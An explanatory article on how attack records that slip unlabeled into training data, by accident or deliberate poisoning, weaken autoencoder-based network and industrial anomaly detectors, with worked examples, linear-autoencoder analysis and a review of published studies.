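# How contaminated training data weakens autoencoder anomaly detectors

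## How reconstruction error detects attacks, and how attacks get into the training data

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller internal code. To detect anomalies, security engineers train an autoencoder on records of normal activity, such as network traffic or sensor readings from a water treatment plant, and have it raise an alarm on any later record that it reproduces badly. The method needs no examples of attacks, so it can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before. However, the training data must contain few or no attacks. If unlabeled attack records get into the training data, the network may learn to reproduce attacks as accurately as normal activity.

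### A network flow and its copy

Detectors for network traffic usually work on flows instead of single packets. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, describe a flow as a two-way exchange of packets that share the same pair of addresses, pair of ports and transport protocol within a certain time. Software then summarises each flow as a row of numbers, including its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. They examined CICIDS2017, one of the field's most used benchmarks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over about five days in 2017, on a test network of 14 machines with 4 more for the attackers.

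FKIE-CAD's *cic ids2017*, a catalogue entry on the dataset, reproduces a few of its rows. One row records a benign flow in which a computer fetches something from a web server. The flow lasts 0.26 seconds, and the computer sends four packets (207 bytes) and receives four (1,709 bytes). Two other benign web flows in the entry are similar. Both have four packets in each direction, with 210 and 209 bytes sent, 1,552 and 1,581 bytes received, and durations of 0.36 and 0.39 seconds.

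That sameness makes compression possible. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies the row of inputs by learned weights, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over one or more layers until a smaller set of numbers, the bottleneck, remains. The second half, the decoder, expands the bottleneck back into a row of the original length. In *FALCON-C*, Bean and Manias (2026) built such a network for traffic from electric-vehicle charging stations. Preprocessing turns the 86 features of each flow into 151 inputs. The encoder narrows these to 80 numbers and then to a bottleneck of 41, and the decoder widens them to 80 and back to 151. Bean and Manias tried bottleneck sizes between 1 and 49. The average error fell quickly up to a size of about 10 and hardly improved after that, but they kept 41 because it gave the lowest average error.

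Training adjusts the weights so that the copy comes out close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the squared reconstruction error, which Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, write as the squared distance between an input x and its copy x̂:

‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

This quantity is the loss that training minimizes, and after training it serves as the anomaly score. Some detectors, such as the one in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), divide the sum by the number of features, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

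One of the attack flows in the FKIE-CAD entry illustrates how the score works. It belongs to a brute-force attack, in which a program tries one password after another, and it goes to a web server, as the benign flows do. The simplest possible autoencoder has a bottleneck that passes no information, so it outputs the same row for every input. The row that minimises the squared error is the average of the training flows. If the training set consists of the three benign web flows, the scores are as follows.

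| | Duration (s) | Packets out | Packets back | Kilobytes out | Kilobytes back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that the network outputs | 0.337 | 4 | 4 | 0.209 | 1.614 | |
| Benign web flow | 0.260 | 4 | 4 | 0.207 | 1.709 | 0.015 |
| Brute-force flow | 5.185 | 7 | 7 | 1.022 | 2.321 | 42.7 |

The attack scores about 2,800 times higher than the benign flow. Most of that difference comes from the duration and the packet counts, partly because of the units. If bytes replaced kilobytes, the byte counts would dominate the score, so real pipelines first rescale all features to a comparable range. A working autoencoder also has a wider bottleneck and can capture how normal flows differ from one another. But its training data contain no five-second password attacks, so it will probably reconstruct one badly. The loss does not guarantee that normal samples will have smaller errors,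 and *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) calls that expectation a heuristic.

One-class training fits a detector to data presumed to be entirely normal. (Donné and colleagues also call it semi-supervised, while Nkashama and colleagues call it unsupervised.) Engineers choose it because normal behaviour is easy to record, whereas labelled attacks are scarce and, for new malware, often do not exist. However, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that the detector never learns an explicit boundary between normal and attack. It learns only what normal looks like, and everything in the training set helps define normal.

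### Thresholds and measures of success

The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Bean and Manias inspected the scores, saw that most benign flows and no attacks fell below 0.5, and set the threshold at 0.6 to leave a margin. Every attack scored above it, but so did some benign training flows, including a small cluster near 1.6. Accuracy on the 65 training flows was 89.23%, which means seven false alarms. They then counted scores from 1.5 to 1.6 as benign too, which raised accuracy to 96.92%. The study had only 82 benign flows in all, and every attack in the dataset generates heavy traffic, so the clean separation is weak evidence that the method would detect subtler attacks.

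Other detectors set the threshold by a rule. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* uses the 95th percentile of the errors on a validation set, which is kept out of training for this purpose. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the errors on the normal training data. On clean data, either rule will flag roughly one normal flow in twenty. Because the second rule depends on training errors, contamination can move the threshold along with the scores. Nkashama and colleagues instead use labels to find the threshold that works best on 20% of the test set, then evaluate the detector on the remaining 80%.

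When grading a detector, researchers usually count attacks as the positive class, the one the detector is supposed to find. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 flows, of which 9,300 (93%) are normal and 700 are attacks. With a 95th-percentile threshold, it flags 560 of the attacks and 465 of the normal flows. The 93% share comes from *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), a study of the messages that devices in electrical substations exchange; the rest of the example is invented.

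| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged flows that are attacks | 560 / 1,025 = 0.55 |
| Recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 560 / 700 = 0.80 |
| False-negative rate | Share of attacks that the detector misses, or 1 − recall | 0.20 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | Share of all flows that the detector sorts correctly | 0.94 |

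Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.93 while missing every attack. The substation study also warns that accuracy can mislead when the threshold is set carelessly.

AUROC and AUPRC don't depend on a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1; the substation autoencoders scored above 0.87. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of attacks in the data, 0.07 in the example, so AUPRC is the stricter measure when attacks are rare. Both describe the error gap, the separation between the reconstruction errors of attacks and those of normal inputs,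 but neither measures how many attacks will get past the threshold in use.

### What counts as contamination, and how much of it there is

Contamination is the presence of unlabelled attack samples in a training set presumed benign. The contamination ratio, α, is the share of the final training set that consists of attacks. With N normal samples and k attack samples,

α = k / (N + k).

Not every paper reports α. Ozbek and colleagues, who worked with data from a water treatment testbed, express their budgets as the number of added attacks relative to the number of clean samples. A 10% budget means adding 10,000 attacks to 100,000 normal samples, so α is 10,000/110,000, or 9.09%. Their smaller budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% correspond to α values of 0.99%, 2.91% and 4.76%. The difference is small at these levels but grows with the budget. A 50% budget would give an α of one third.

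Donné and colleagues instead raise α by removing normal samples while keeping the anomalous ones fixed. A training set with 1,000 anomalies and 99,000 normal samples has an α of 1%, and raising it to 10% means cutting the normal samples to 9,000. Contamination rises while the amount of normal data falls sharply, so either change could cause a drop in performance. An α of 10% therefore describes rather different training sets in the two studies.

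The unit of counting can matter more than the formula. A port scan, in which an attacker probes many ports of a machine to see which are open, leaves a separate flow for nearly every probe. Port scans account for 158,842 of the roughly 2.8 million flows in the original CICIDS2017, or 5.6%, while the Heartbleed attack accounts for 11. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release of the dataset and removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which leaves 7,695 port-scan flows out of 1.7 million, or 0.4%. Removing duplicates before training can therefore change α by a factor of ten even when the attacker did exactly the same thing. Donné and colleagues tabulate earlier studies that report ratios from 0.1% to 76%. The highest comes from work on gradual machine wear, where most of a record may already show some degradation.

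Contamination differs from three other problems that also weaken detectors, one of which is noisy features. Ozbek and colleagues test noisy features separately by adding random noise to some of the normal records, with a spread of 0.15 times each feature's standard deviation. The training set stays the same size and contains no attacks. In contamination, attack records are mixed in with the benign ones, and their values are unaltered.

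Drift is a change in normal behaviour after training, for example when a software update alters how devices communicate. It typically causes a run of false alarms, whereas contamination is expected to cause missed attacks. The distinction is less clear in some fields. For machine maintenance, Donné and colleagues list changes in operating conditions among the sources of contamination.

In evasion, the attacker changes the attack so that an already trained detector scores it as normal, and leaves the training data alone. According to Ozbek and colleagues, most adversarial research on industrial control systems has studied evasion, and much less has studied corrupted training data.

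### How attacks get into the training data

An intruder may already be inside the network when engineers start recording training data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion investigated by the incident-response firm Mandiant in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network appliances, lasted nearly 400. A team that records a month of traffic to train a detector could easily have a spy on the network the whole time. The team may also be unable to check afterwards, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

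These figures cover only organisations that suffered a break-in, so they don't give the probability that a given recording contains one. They also don't measure how much traffic the intruder generated. A patient intruder may generate very few flows, in which case α stays tiny, but such flows are hard to remove by hand. In the survey behind Nokia's *Critical networks face stealthy intrusions, record-breaking DDoS attacks and rising cryptographic demands* (2025), 63% of telecom operators had faced at least one "living off the land" attack, one that uses tools already present on the victim's systems, in the past year.

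Infected devices are a more everyday source of attacks in training data. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) considers detectors that learn from traffic at the gateways of networks already in use, where a household camera or router may be running malware before training begins. It cites Nokia's 2023 figures, which show that malware infected about 0.1% of connected devices each month and that the monthly rate in residential networks had been 2% since 2019. In 2025, Nokia estimated that over 100million home internet connections were compromised, or 4% of the world's total. The 4% is the share of connections compromised at one time and the 2% is a monthly infection rate, so the two figures don't show that infections doubled. Both rates are high enough to matter. If 4% of homes were infected and infections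 were independent, a training set drawn from 100 homes would have a 98% chance of including at least one infected home.

The contamination ratio α depends on both the share of devices that are infected and the traffic each one sends. Suppose 2% of devices carry malware. If each sends as many flows as a healthy device and half of those flows are malicious, α is 1%. If each scans constantly and sends fifty malicious flows for every flow from a healthy device, α is about 50%. Kamiguchi and Nishio therefore treat the share of affected gateways and the share of malicious flows at each one as separate unknowns.

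Attacks can also remain in the training data after someone has tried to remove them. Network datasets are commonly labelled by a rule that marks a flow as an attack if it runs between the attacker's address and the victim's during the attack's time window, and as benign otherwise. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, describes datasets as prone to mislabelling for this reason, and also reports incorrect timestamps and undocumented gaps in the recordings. If the documented window opens five minutes late, the first five minutes of the attack are labelled benign.

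This happened in CICIDS2017. Engelen and colleagues found that the published attack times were imprecise and had to adjust them before they could reproduce the labels. They also found that the program that assembles the flows closed a connection at the first packet with a FIN flag, although that flag only means that one side has finished sending. The leftover packets became separate flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset. When one of these flows timed out, the program sometimes swapped source and destination in the next flow. Because the labelling rule depends on direction, an attack flow recorded backwards could be labelled benign. After the repair, the number of botnet flows rose from 1,956 to 2,208, partly because some had been mislabelled.

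Mistakes also ran in the opposite direction. Engelen and colleagues found that most flows labelled as brute-force attacks carried no data from the attacker, and removing them cut the count from 1,365 to 151. (The brute-force flow in the worked example, with 1,022 bytes out, does carry data.) *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (Lanvin and colleagues, 2022) also reports attacks that were not correctly labelled, and notes that practitioners often treat labels as ground truth and rarely verify them. A researcher who removes the labelled attacks from this dataset may therefore still be training on contaminated data without knowing it. The first recording day is safer because the attacks began on the second, but an operator of a live network can seldom be sure of having an attack-free day.

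Some traffic has no obviously correct label. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) gives the example of a port scan. The scanning program sends one packet to a closed port, and the operating system may then automatically resend it twice. Those two extra packets could be labelled as part of the scan or as ordinary operating system behaviour, so small contamination ratios, which depend on such labels, are also imprecise.

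In industrial plants, the training data often come from a historian, the database that stores past process readings. According to Ozbek and colleagues, attack periods can enter an archive of supposedly normal operation through missing labels, misaligned event windows and careless merging of exported files. These errors can happen without malice or any change to the running plant. A detector that periodically retrains on traffic it has passed as normal can also end up training on attacks it missed.

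An attacker may also contaminate the data on purpose, which is called poisoning. Nkashama and colleagues describe the aim as weakening the detector in general or leaving an opening for a later intrusion. Poisoning can do more damage than accidental contamination of the same size, because the attacker may choose which samples to plant. However, most contamination experiments do not model a very capable attacker. Ozbek and colleagues insert existing attack records, either at random or by picking those closest to the average normal record, and state that both methods are weaker than an attack optimised against a known model. Their results apply to bad record-keeping and modest sabotage, and only indirectly to a determined expert.

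### The argument in four steps

Donné and colleagues sketch the expected damage as two pairs of curves. After training on clean data, the errors of normal samples and the errors of anomalies form two separate humps. After training on contaminated data the humps overlap. Four steps lead from attacks in the training set to attacks that go unnoticed:

1. The loss treats an attack like any other training sample. It adds up squared errors and has no term for whether a record is benign, so training works to reduce the error on a brute-force flow filed as benign just as it does for a web request.
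2. The network has the capacity and the training time to fit the attacks. With a very narrow bottleneck, or a short training run, the planted attacks might keep their high errors to the end.
3. The fit carries over to attacks that the detector meets later. A network that has learned to copy one particular port scan is no worse at catching password guessing unless the two have enough in common.
4. The errors of those later attacks then fall below the threshold. If the error of a brute-force flow drops from 42.7 to 5 and the threshold is 1, the error gap has narrowed a great deal and the alarm still sounds.

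Only the claim about the loss follows directly from a formula. Whether the claims about capacity, carry-over and the position of the threshold hold depends on the network and dataset. If any of them fails, the detector can still catch attacks despite the contamination.

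## Why the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the attacks as well

When the training data contains attacks, reconstructing them accurately also lowers the training loss. How well an autoencoder learns to do this depends on its capacity and on how similar the attacks are to one another. For the simplest kind of autoencoder, a short calculation gives the exact contamination ratio at which the gap in reconstruction error between attacks and normal data disappears.

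### The loss has no term for the class of a record

In Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, the standard training loss is a plain average of the errors of all samples. With N normal records and k attacks, the errors sum to N times the average normal error, Eₙ, plus k times the average attack error, Eₐ. Dividing by N + k gives

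L = (1 − α) Eₙ + α Eₐ.

Normal records carry more weight in the loss only because there are more of them. At α = 5%, lowering the average normal error by 1 reduces the loss as much as lowering the average attack error by 19. But attack errors start much higher, so they can fall much further. The brute-force flow in the earlier example had an error of 42.7, against 0.015 for a benign flow. In a training set with one such attack and 1,000 such benign flows, the attack would contribute 42.7 to the total squared error, and the benign flows together would contribute 15.

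*Noise & pattern* (2025), a paper on finding defects in images, calls the reconstruction objective "indifferent to whether inputs are normal or anomalous" and notes that a narrower bottleneck does not change the objective. But a narrower bottleneck does limit how well the network can reconstruct its inputs, and the linear case shows by how much.

### What a linear autoencoder keeps

A linear autoencoder has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Few real detectors are this simple. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that the squared error of such a network has a single minimum, apart from equivalent ways of dividing the same calculation between encoder and decoder. At that minimum, a network with a bottleneck of size p projects each input onto the first p principal directions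 of the training data.

The principal directions are perpendicular, and the data vary most along the first, next most along the second, and so on. Each direction is usually a combination of several features. Projection keeps a record's position along the first p directions and replaces its position along the others with the training average. The reconstruction error of a new record is therefore its squared distance from the subspace spanned by the kept directions. The average error on the training set is the sum of the variances along the dropped directions.

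This result extends beyond the networks Baldi and Hornik studied. They left out the constant terms, but *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that including them amounts to subtracting the training mean from every record first. Adding linear layers doesn't change the result either, as long as none is narrower than the bottleneck. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global one, at any depth and width.

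The principal directions come from the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Let Σₙ and Σₐ be the covariance matrices of the normal records and the attacks, and let δ be the vector from the normal mean to the attack mean. The mean of the contaminated training set lies a fraction α of the way along δ. Normal records are therefore centred at −αδ from the overall mean, and attacks at (1 − α)δ. Each class contributes its own covariance plus the effect of this offset:

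Σ = (1 − α)(Σₙ + α²δδᵀ) + α(Σₐ + (1 − α)²δδᵀ)

= (1 − α)Σₙ + αΣₐ + α(1 − α)δδᵀ.

The last term adds α(1 − α)‖δ‖² of variance, all of it along the line between the two means. A linear autoencoder selects directions only by their variance, so it will keep this one if enough attacks lie on the same side of the normal data.

### When attacks displace a normal direction

Suppose that attacks have the same covariance as normal records, and that δ points along a principal direction that clean training drops. Call the variance of normal records along that direction s, and the variance along the weakest direction that clean training keeps λ. The attack direction takes the place of the weakest kept direction when

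s + α(1 − α)‖δ‖² > λ.

For small α, this happens at roughly α = (λ − s)/‖δ‖². Doubling the distance between the classes cuts the required contamination to about a quarter, so the attacks that stand out most after clean training need the fewest planted samples to hide them.

Suppose normal records have three uncorrelated features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with means of 0 and variances of 4, 1 and 0.01. Attacks have the same variances but are shifted by 5 along x₃. An autoencoder with a bottleneck of size 2 keeps x₁ and x₂ when trained on clean data, so the average error is 0.01 for a normal record and 25 + 0.01 = 25.01 for an attack.

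| α | Variance along x₃ | Features kept | Normal error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | x₁, x₂ | 0.01 | 25.01 |
| 1% | 0.26 | x₁, x₂ | 0.01 | 24.51 |
| 4% | 0.97 | x₁, x₂ | 0.05 | 23.05 |
| 5% | 1.20 | x₁, x₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.26 | x₁, x₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Up to 4% contamination, only the shift in the mean does damage. At α = 4% the network outputs 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 for x₃ instead of 0, so the normal error becomes 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.05 and the attack error 0.01 + 4.8² = 23.05. The variance along x₃ passes 1 at α = 4.13%. Above that, the network copies x₃ and drops x₂, along which the two classes look the same. Both errors are then 1, and AUROC falls to 0.5 if the classes have the same distribution along x₂.

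At α = 5%, keeping x₁ and x₂ would leave an error of 0.07 on normal records and 22.57 on attacks. Switching to x₁ and x₃ raises the normal part of the loss by 0.88 and lowers the attack part by 1.08. The total loss drops from 1.20 to 1.00, even though the error on normal records is about 14 times as high.

The network can also leave the old solution. Baldi and Hornik showed that every solution other than the best one is a saddle point, where the loss decreases in at least one direction. Kunin and colleagues describe this descent as rotating a direction the network keeps towards one with more variance. In the example, the loss falls steadily as the network turns from x₂ to x₃. A detector first trained on clean data and later retrained on contaminated data can therefore end up in the same state, given enough training.

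A larger shift lowers the α at which the switch happens. If the shift is 10 instead of 5, the switch happens at α = 1%, and if it is 3, at α = 12.6%. Below a shift of about 1.99 the switch never happens, because α(1 − α) cannot exceed one quarter.

Attacks can also add variance without moving the mean, for example when half of them raise x₃ and half lower it. If they are centred on the normal data and have a variance of 25 along x₃, the added variance comes from the term αΣₐ, and the switch happens at α = 3.96%, almost the same as before.

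The collapse is sudden partly because the attacks in this example line up with a single principal direction. Suppose they are instead shifted by 3 along x₂ and by 4 along x₃, still a distance of 5. An autoencoder trained on clean data reproduces the x₂ part of the shift, so the attack error starts at 16.01. As α rises, the kept direction tilts gradually away from x₂ and towards the attacks. The attack error falls to 12.66 at α = 1% and to 3.74 at 5%, while the normal error rises to 0.27, so the gap narrows but does not vanish. Real data probably behave more like this, since attacks seldom line up with a single principal direction.

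A linear network learns directions rather than individual records, so it can also reconstruct attacks it has never seen if they lie along a direction it has learned. After the switch to x₃, a new attack shifted by 50 along x₃, or by 5 the opposite way, also has an average error of 1. But contamination with one kind of attack can make another kind easier to detect. An anomaly shifted by 5 along x₂ has an average error of 0.01 after clean training, because the network copies x₂, and 26 after the switch.

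### Spare capacity

In the example, the variance of x₂ protects the detector because the network can copy the attacks only by reconstructing x₂ less accurately. If the variance of x₂ is set to 0.01 as well, normal records vary appreciably only along x₁, and one of the two numbers in the bottleneck is barely needed to reconstruct them. The network then has spare capacity, meaning more capacity than the normal data need.

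Any α above zero now removes the gap. Even a single attack in a million records makes the variance along x₃ larger than 0.01, so the best solution keeps x₁ and x₃, and normal and attack records both have an error of 0.01. The error on normal records does not increase, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

The exact tie between x₂ and x₃ makes clean training unpredictable too. The network can use its second number for x₂, x₃ or any mixture of them with the same loss, so the attack error could be anything from 0.01 to 25.01. But the vulnerability does not depend on the tie. If x₂ has a variance of 0.011, a network trained on clean data keeps x₂ and detects the attacks well, yet an α of 0.004%, or four attacks in 100,000 records, is enough to make it keep x₃ instead.

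Many engineers add a penalty on the squared size of the weights (an L2 penalty, closely related to weight decay), which delays this damage and makes it more gradual. Kunin and colleagues prove that a linear autoencoder with this penalty does not reproduce any direction whose variance is below the penalty strength, and only partly reproduces those just above it. With a strength of 0.1, on the scale of the average error per record, the attacks have no effect on the choice of directions until α reaches 0.36%. At 1% their error is still about 3.7, compared with 0.01 for normal records, but at 5% it falls to 0.17.

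Finite training has a similar effect. The calculation assumes that the network has reached the minimum of its training loss, but it may take a long time to learn to reconstruct a rare attack. In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) prove for a simple nonlinear autoencoder that normal records can have lower errors than well-separated outliers for a limited period early in training.

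### Attacks that point in many directions

So far, all attacks have moved the same feature. Suppose instead there are 100 quiet features like x₃, each with a variance of 0.01, and each attack shifts one of them by 5, up or down at random. Normal records still vary along x₁ and x₂ with variances of 4 and 1. After clean training, the average error is 100 × 0.01 = 1 for normal records and 1 + 5² = 26 for attacks.

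At α = 10%, only one record in a thousand is an attack on any given feature. The attacks raise the variance of each quiet feature from 0.01 to 0.035, far below the 1 needed to displace x₂, so the network keeps x₁ and x₂ and the errors stay at 1 and 26. No contamination ratio would be high enough to change this, since each quiet feature would have a variance of only 0.26 even if every record were an attack. When all the attacks moved the same feature, a ratio of about 4% was enough.

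Scatter also limits the harm from spare capacity. If x₂ has a variance of 0.01, the network has one spare number, but the attacks now occupy 100 directions. Using it for one of those directions lowers the average attack error only from 26 to about 25.75. The network would need about 100 spare numbers to copy all the attacks.

The damage therefore depends on more than the contamination ratio. A port scan leaves thousands of similar flows and acts like the attacks on a single feature, while a mixture of unrelated intrusions is closer to the scattered case. This is one reason published experiments on contamination disagree.

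### Depth, width and bottleneck size in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear autoencoder can reconstruct attacks without dropping a direction that normal records use. In the first example, the variances were 4, 1 and 0.01 and the bottleneck had size 2. Normal records rarely have an x₁ beyond ±8, so a much larger value can mark an attack. An encoder could store x₁ and x₂, but add 100 to the first number whenever x₃ is above 2.5. When the first number is above 50, the decoder could subtract the 100 and set x₃ to 5. The error would then be 0.01 for both normal records and attacks, at any α above zero. The linear network needed 4.13% contamination before it copied the attacks, and it then copied normal records less accurately. The nonlinear network could avoid that loss, although ordinary training may not find this particular solution.

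Bottleneck size is therefore a less reliable limit than it was in the linear case. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes an extreme case. In theory, a sufficiently powerful encoder could assign each training example a single number, and the decoder could map that number back to the example. The width and depth of the other layers would then limit the network.

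Large networks store individual training examples. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) describes experiments with networks that had more weights than they needed to fit their training data. When the researchers repeatedly fed a network's output back in as its next input, the output usually settled on one of the training images. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) reports autoencoders that stored 2,000 images of handwritten digits in this way, and others that stored 1,000 small photographs. A linear autoencoder cannot store separate records like this, because whenever it reproduces two records exactly, it also reproduces every point on the line through them.

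Memorisation removes some of the protection that comes from attacks being scattered. A large enough network could store 100 unrelated attacks one by one, and their training errors would fall to nearly zero. But later attacks may still stand out, because if the network pulls inputs towards stored examples, a new attack will have a low error only if it closely resembles one of them. Port scans are similar enough that memorising one would probably hide the next, but memorising an unusual intrusion might hide little else.

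Some intrusion detectors are large enough that memorizing individual training flows is a concern. The charging-station autoencoder that Bean and Manias built has 30,720 weights, while its 65 training flows contain only 9,815 values. A network of the same size trained on the 1.7 million flows in the cleaned-up CICIDS2017 data would have to find patterns that many flows share.

Experiments on bottleneck size mostly use clean training data and images. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) used only healthy scans for training. On a set of chest X-rays, AUROC was 0.605 with a bottleneck of 128, rose to 0.729 with a bottleneck of 4, and fell to 0.665 with a bottleneck of 1. On brain scans, the best size was 32, with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.708 for a bottleneck of 4. Cai and colleagues explain these results by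 arguing that the ideal code holds exactly as much information as normal images contain. A larger code has room for lesions, and a smaller one loses healthy detail.

Other studies found the same trade-off. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, reports that too large a code leads to missed anomalies and that the best size tends to be larger when normal images are more varied. In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), an ordinary deep autoencoder generally got worse at detecting unusual particle collisions as its code grew from 4 numbers to 8 and 12. *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) found that a deeper decoder copies both normal and abnormal image patches better, while a weaker one fits normal images less well.

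An engineer therefore cannot just shrink the network until the attacks no longer fit, because the size that suits the normal data is unknown in advance and choosing it by the average training error favours larger networks. Based on the linear example, most of the 41 numbers in Bean and Manias's bottleneck look like spare capacity, because the error hardly improved beyond a size of about 10.

There is also evidence that capacity is not decisive. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, removed the bottleneck, either by making the code at least as large as the input or by adding skip connections, which let data bypass the code. Their networks did not simply copy every input, which is the usual worry about such designs. With photographs of objects as normal data and images of house numbers as anomalies, skip connections raised the AUROC of a standard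 autoencoder from 0.686 to 0.816. On eight sets of tabular data, the average AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.872. On one pair of image sets, with clothing as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.912. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the nonlinear layers and the training procedure discourage the network from copying everything.

Yong and Brintrup also trained on clean data, however, so the loss never rewarded their networks for copying an anomaly. Contamination adds that reward. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) shows that a network can be insensitive to extra width after clean training and still be vulnerable to contamination. Its autoencoder has a code built from bounded intervals. Widening the code improved the copies of normal records but left the errors of outliers high, and AUROC levelled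 off well before the code reached 200 units. But when the researchers added anomalies to the training data of seven small datasets, average AUROC fell from 0.833 to 0.751 at 5% contamination, 0.735 at 10% and 0.720 at 20%. More than two thirds of the drop came with the first 5%, as one might expect if the network had spare capacity.

### An early account of the causes

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) gave one of the earlier explanations of the problem in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, with zeros as the normal class and twos as 5% contamination. The network had two layers of 1,000 units on each side of a 32-number code. After 10,000 passes through the data, it reproduced zeros and twos about equally well.

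Beggel and colleagues argued that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct anomalies because its objective rewards an exact copy of every training image. Normal images dominate the early updates because there are so many of them. Once their errors are small, they have little further influence on the weights, and the large remaining errors of the anomalies dominate instead. The researchers doubted that a smaller network or stopping training earlier would solve this, because either would also give worse copies of normal images, which raises the threshold and leaves anomalies undetected.

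The linear example supports most of this account but qualifies the part about smaller networks. With variances of 4, 1 and 0.01, an autoencoder with a bottleneck of 2 detects attacks well at α = 4%, while one with a bottleneck of 3 reconstructs every input perfectly and so detects no attacks. A smaller network can help, then, if its size happens to suit the normal data.

The damage in the MNIST experiment was false alarms rather than missed anomalies. Beggel and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training errors, and the detector flagged more and more new zeros as training went on. They attributed this to the growing overlap between the errors of the two classes, but overlap alone would leave only about a tenth of the zeros above the threshold. The network had probably also learned to reconstruct its training images much better than new ones, so new images of both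 classes exceeded a threshold based on training errors. Such overfitting could occur without any contamination.

### Anomalies that the network copies after clean training

An autoencoder can reproduce anomalies well even when its training data contain none. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder trained on clean data gives zero error to some points that lie arbitrarily far from all of that data. This happens because projection leaves any point in the learned subspace unchanged, and the subspace extends without limit. In the first example, the autoencoder trained on clean data keeps x₁ and x₂, so a record with x₁ = 1,000 and the other features at 0 has an error of exactly 0. That is lower than the average error of normal records, even though the record lies 500 standard deviations from the mean.

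The problem persists in nonlinear networks. Most use ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, the same units tend to keep outputting 0, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a single two-dimensional cloud and found an area well outside the cloud where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the cloud. A network with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs, avoided this. But when the data formed two clouds, the sigmoid network reconstructed points in a band between them unexpectedly well.

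Bouman and Heskes found similar failures with images. An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers, reconstructed an image resembling none of them with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real training image was 8.47. The code was too narrow for the autoencoder to have learned to copy every input, so that cannot explain the failure. However, they constructed this image by searching the code for areas of low error, so the result shows what an attacker trying to evade detection might achieve, not how often ordinary anomalies go undetected. The failures also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some appeared and disappeared between one pass through the data and the next.

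An autoencoder can also reconstruct ordinary anomalies well without having trained on them. Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023), in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, trained a standard autoencoder on the digit 8 alone. It separated most other digits well, with AUROCs between 0.886 and 0.991. For the digit 1, the AUROC was 0.278, far worse than guessing, which means that a 1 usually had a lower error than an 8. A plausible reason is that a network that can draw an 8 can easily draw a single stroke. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) makes the general point that low error on normal data is not enough to make an autoencoder a good detector.

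A small error gap therefore doesn't prove contamination, because clean training data can produce the same gap in the linear example. Suppose normal records have variances of 4, 0.01 and 0.01, and the training data contain some attacks shifted by 5 along x₃. The average error is 0.01 for both normal records and attacks. Now suppose the training data are clean and the attacks are shifted by 5 along x₁, which the network copies anyway. Both average errors are again 0.01. Removing attacks from the training set would restore the gap only in the contaminated case, since the clean set contains none.

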